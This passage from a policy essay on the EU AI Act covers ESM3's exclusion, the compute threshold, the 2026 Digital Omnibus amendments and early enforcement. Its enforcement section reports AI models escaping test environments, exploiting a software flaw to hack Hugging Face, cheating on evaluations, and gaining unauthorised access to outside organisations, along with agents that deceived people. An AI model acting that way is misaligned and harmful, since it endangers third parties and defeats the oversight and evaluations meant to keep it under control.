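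The exclusion seems inconsistent with Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold and lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider. Legislators evidently had biological models in mind, but the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose.

The paper offers four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or revise the guidelines to cover models that are general within one field. Legislators could amend the Act to allow a model to be classified as posing systemic risk even if it is not general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

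Revising the language criterion alone might still leave out the smallest model, which anyone can download and which is the paper's main concern. The paper gives that model's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but the usual estimate for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens is 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter model, which is behind safety filters. If so, the smallest model also falls short of the guidelines' compute figure, and removing only the language requirement would bring in just the larger model.

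Researchers still disagree about how dangerous ESM3 is. The ratings for each step are subjective judgements without experimental support, and an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Some researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, while others warn that AI could help attackers considerably. Under test 2, such disagreement is a reason for precaution if the concern rests on more than conjecture. A mapping based on the model's documented abilities probably meets that condition, but only narrowly.

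### Companies as their own inspectors

Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act's protection could be much weaker than its text suggests. The Act sets open-ended goals, such as reducing risk to an "acceptable" level, and lets companies interpret them, even though companies may judge risks very differently from the people exposed to them. Public authorities step in mainly when they suspect a breach. Smuha and Yeung focus mostly on high-risk systems, but they note that providers of general-purpose models may also conduct their own audits, without an independent auditor or a licence.

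The usual defence of this arrangement is that companies know their own products best. Smuha and Yeung answer by citing Larson and Jordan, who found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, which relies on manufacturers' own assessments, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of recalls also depends on how hard authorities look for unsafe toys. It may be even weaker evidence about AI models, because outside testers have no settled safety standard to apply to them.

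Smuha and Yeung call the regime for high-risk systems "permissive rather than precautionary". Both they and AEI compare it with the regulation of medicines, and so measure the Act against the strong version of the precautionary principle. Smuha and Yeung are right that the Act mostly falls short of that version, but the weaker version does not require a licence.

### What could replace the compute threshold

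Critics on both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. Smuha and Yeung call the threshold "rather arbitrary", although they mistakenly describe it as a measure of the amount of training data. They add that the industry is moving towards smaller but more capable models, which may escape the stricter duties. Carey observes that developers can also make a model more capable without increasing its training compute, by using less computing power to train it and more when it answers questions. The threshold can also catch a large model that poses no systemic risk.

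They agree much less on what should take its place:

| Critic | Preferred change |
|---|---|
| Ebers | Benchmarks based on real-world evidence, to supplement or replace the compute figure |
| AEI | Rules for specific applications in place of general ones |
| *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* | Designation by capability, including for models specialised in one field |
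| Smuha and Yeung | No substitute figure; their criticism points towards independent audits and stronger public oversight |
| Carey | No substitute figure; possible duties for companies that build on the models, with a warning about the burden on small firms |

The Commission could adopt Ebers's benchmarks under its existing powers. However, a provider can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, whereas it can calculate compute before training begins. Compute is also easier to verify than a claim about what a model can do. These advantages support keeping the compute threshold as a first filter, which is how the Act uses it.

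Switching to benchmarks would not end the dispute, because some results will be inconclusive. Ebers's demand for sufficient evidence implies that a model with inconclusive results should not face the stricter duties. The argument for regulating ESM3 implies that such a model should face them, since it supports applying those duties while researchers still disagree about the danger.

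## What the simplification drive of 2025 and 2026 changed

### The pressure for a pause

The campaign against the AI Act began within weeks of its entry into force on 1 August 2024. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that the EU's technology laws held back innovation, and particularly criticised precautionary laws that restrict companies before any harm occurs. One of his examples was the Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models.

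The United States added pressure at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. That same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. This would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but only after harm had occurred. The withdrawal is still disputed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps it left and reports renewed calls for liability legislation.

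In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused within days, and the duties for general-purpose models began as scheduled on 2 August 2025.

By autumn 2025 the European Commission had changed its mind about high-risk AI systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have started the duties for these systems only once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other aids were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Commission had tabled about a dozen such "omnibus" bills since February 2025, on subjects from defence to agriculture, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

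### New dates and lighter duties

Parliament approved the amended proposal on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), described the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council approved the proposal on 29 June. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 24 July as the date of publication and 27 July as the date of entry into force, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

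Parliament and the Council dropped the conditional start and fixed the dates. The text they adopted, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the timetable as follows:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
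| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterward. One unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a CV-sorting tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without complying, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may be short, depending on what authorities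 count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Smaller firms gained more. The Act already made allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Omnibus extends several of them to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category. These companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, the maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million for such a breach, down from €15 million.

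Legislators also narrowed some of the Act's duties. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Where other product laws already give equal protection, the Commission may set aside the overlapping parts of the Act.

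The new ban, by contrast, tightens the Act. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material. The recitals cite the widespread use of these tools and the harm to their victims. In EU law this is prevention rather than precaution, because nobody seriously doubted the risk.

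### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The Omnibus did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the compute threshold that Draghi had criticised. Its main change to the rules for general-purpose models was to remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. This closes one route by which the recital on the precautionary principle in the Code of Practice might have gained more legal weight.

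The simplification drive gave the AI Office more powers. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises, order companies to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

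One authority can now examine a company's model together with the chatbot the company built on it. This partly answers Carey's objection that duties on AI models do not address the risks of finished systems. But the change adds no safety duties for the product, and it does not help when an unrelated company builds the product, because national authorities still supervise that company.

### Did new knowledge justify the changes?

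The Act includes a way to carry out the review that test 5 requires. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the compute threshold by delegated act. The amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

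The Commission may use this power to raise or lower the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example as algorithms become more efficient. From a precautionary point of view, the weakness is that the threshold is tied to the state of the art rather than to danger. The Commission could raise it because large models had become common, even if nobody had shown that they were safe.

Article 112 also requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole. The new timetable will leave it with less to cover in the first report, because by then the rules for high-risk uses will have applied for 20 months and those for regulated products for only a year.

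The nudifier ban is the only 2026 change that cites this review procedure. The recitals to the Omnibus instead state that the delay was needed because the standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. They maintain that the changes leave the level of protection intact, and do not suggest that high-risk AI had proved safer than legislators believed in 2024.

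Under the precautionary principle, new knowledge can justify relaxing a measure. If research had shown that hiring software rarely discriminates, test 5 would have supported lighter rules. A missing standard is not evidence about the risk, but it does affect proportionality. Standards turn general requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into steps that a company can follow and an authority can check. Without them, companies might spend heavily on the wrong measures, and authorities in different countries might demand different things. A delay for this reason is defensible if it lasts no longer than the standards take to complete. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the standards more closely than the fixed dates do, but fixed dates give companies more certainty and prevent an open-ended postponement.

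Competitiveness is the hardest reason to reconcile with precaution, because test 4 gives public health more weight than economic costs. Legislators may still decide that society should accept more risk in exchange for growth, but they did not claim to be doing so here. The Omnibus cites competitiveness mainly to support joint standards for companies that fall under several laws, and justifies the delay by pointing to late standards. The political pressure before the proposal suggests that competitiveness mattered more than the recitals indicate, but the shortage of standards is still real.

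The procedure was also a problem, because the Commission published a staff working document with its proposal but no full impact assessment. Under test 4, authorities should examine the disadvantages of postponing protection by 16 months for some uses, for the people it would have protected, as well as the savings to business.

### Objections from both sides

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as over-regulation that demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. This is largely true of high-risk uses such as hiring, where a large company will face almost the same duties in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. It is less true of machinery makers, to whom the Act no longer applies directly, or of companies whose systems reach the market before the new dates.

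Businesses have complained about the simplification drive as a whole. Stan cites a Politico survey of 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints cover many sectors, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act itself.

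Stan also reports that digital-rights groups think the drive goes too far, at a time when the EU is weakening its data protection law as well as delaying the AI Act. The exemption for systems already on the market gives their objection some force. The delay would be easier to defend as temporary if every system had to comply once it ended.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the responsible unit at 36. The Omnibus instructs the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of posts.

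The AI Office quickly took its first formal step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent the requests to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The unit has roughly one member for each of them. The article describes two lines of inquiry, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

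By then, the safety questions applied to actual incidents. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts a similar case that Google reported in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

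Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has used these incidents to defend regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports a speech in which Virkkunen cited agents that escaped their environments and deceived people, and argued that regulation builds the trust innovation needs. On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

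Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A precautionary regulator should respond to new evidence this way, although a request for information does not by itself make any model safer.

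It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents at all. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The exemption is easier to invoke for an unreleased model than for one already on the market, and OpenAI's flagship model was among those that escaped. If the exemption applies, it leaves a serious gap, because the tests the rules rely on put outsiders at risk this summer.

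Critics in Parliament also want faster enforcement. Uuk quotes Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026). The same month, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A review under test 5 would need this kind of evidence.

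Some MEPs have gone further and proposed adding liability provisions to the Act, which would bring back part of what the Commission withdrew in 2025. The testing exemption would also require new legislation, because Article 51(3) only allows changes to the thresholds and indicators used to classify a model. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to tighten the rules, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantage if other countries did not follow.
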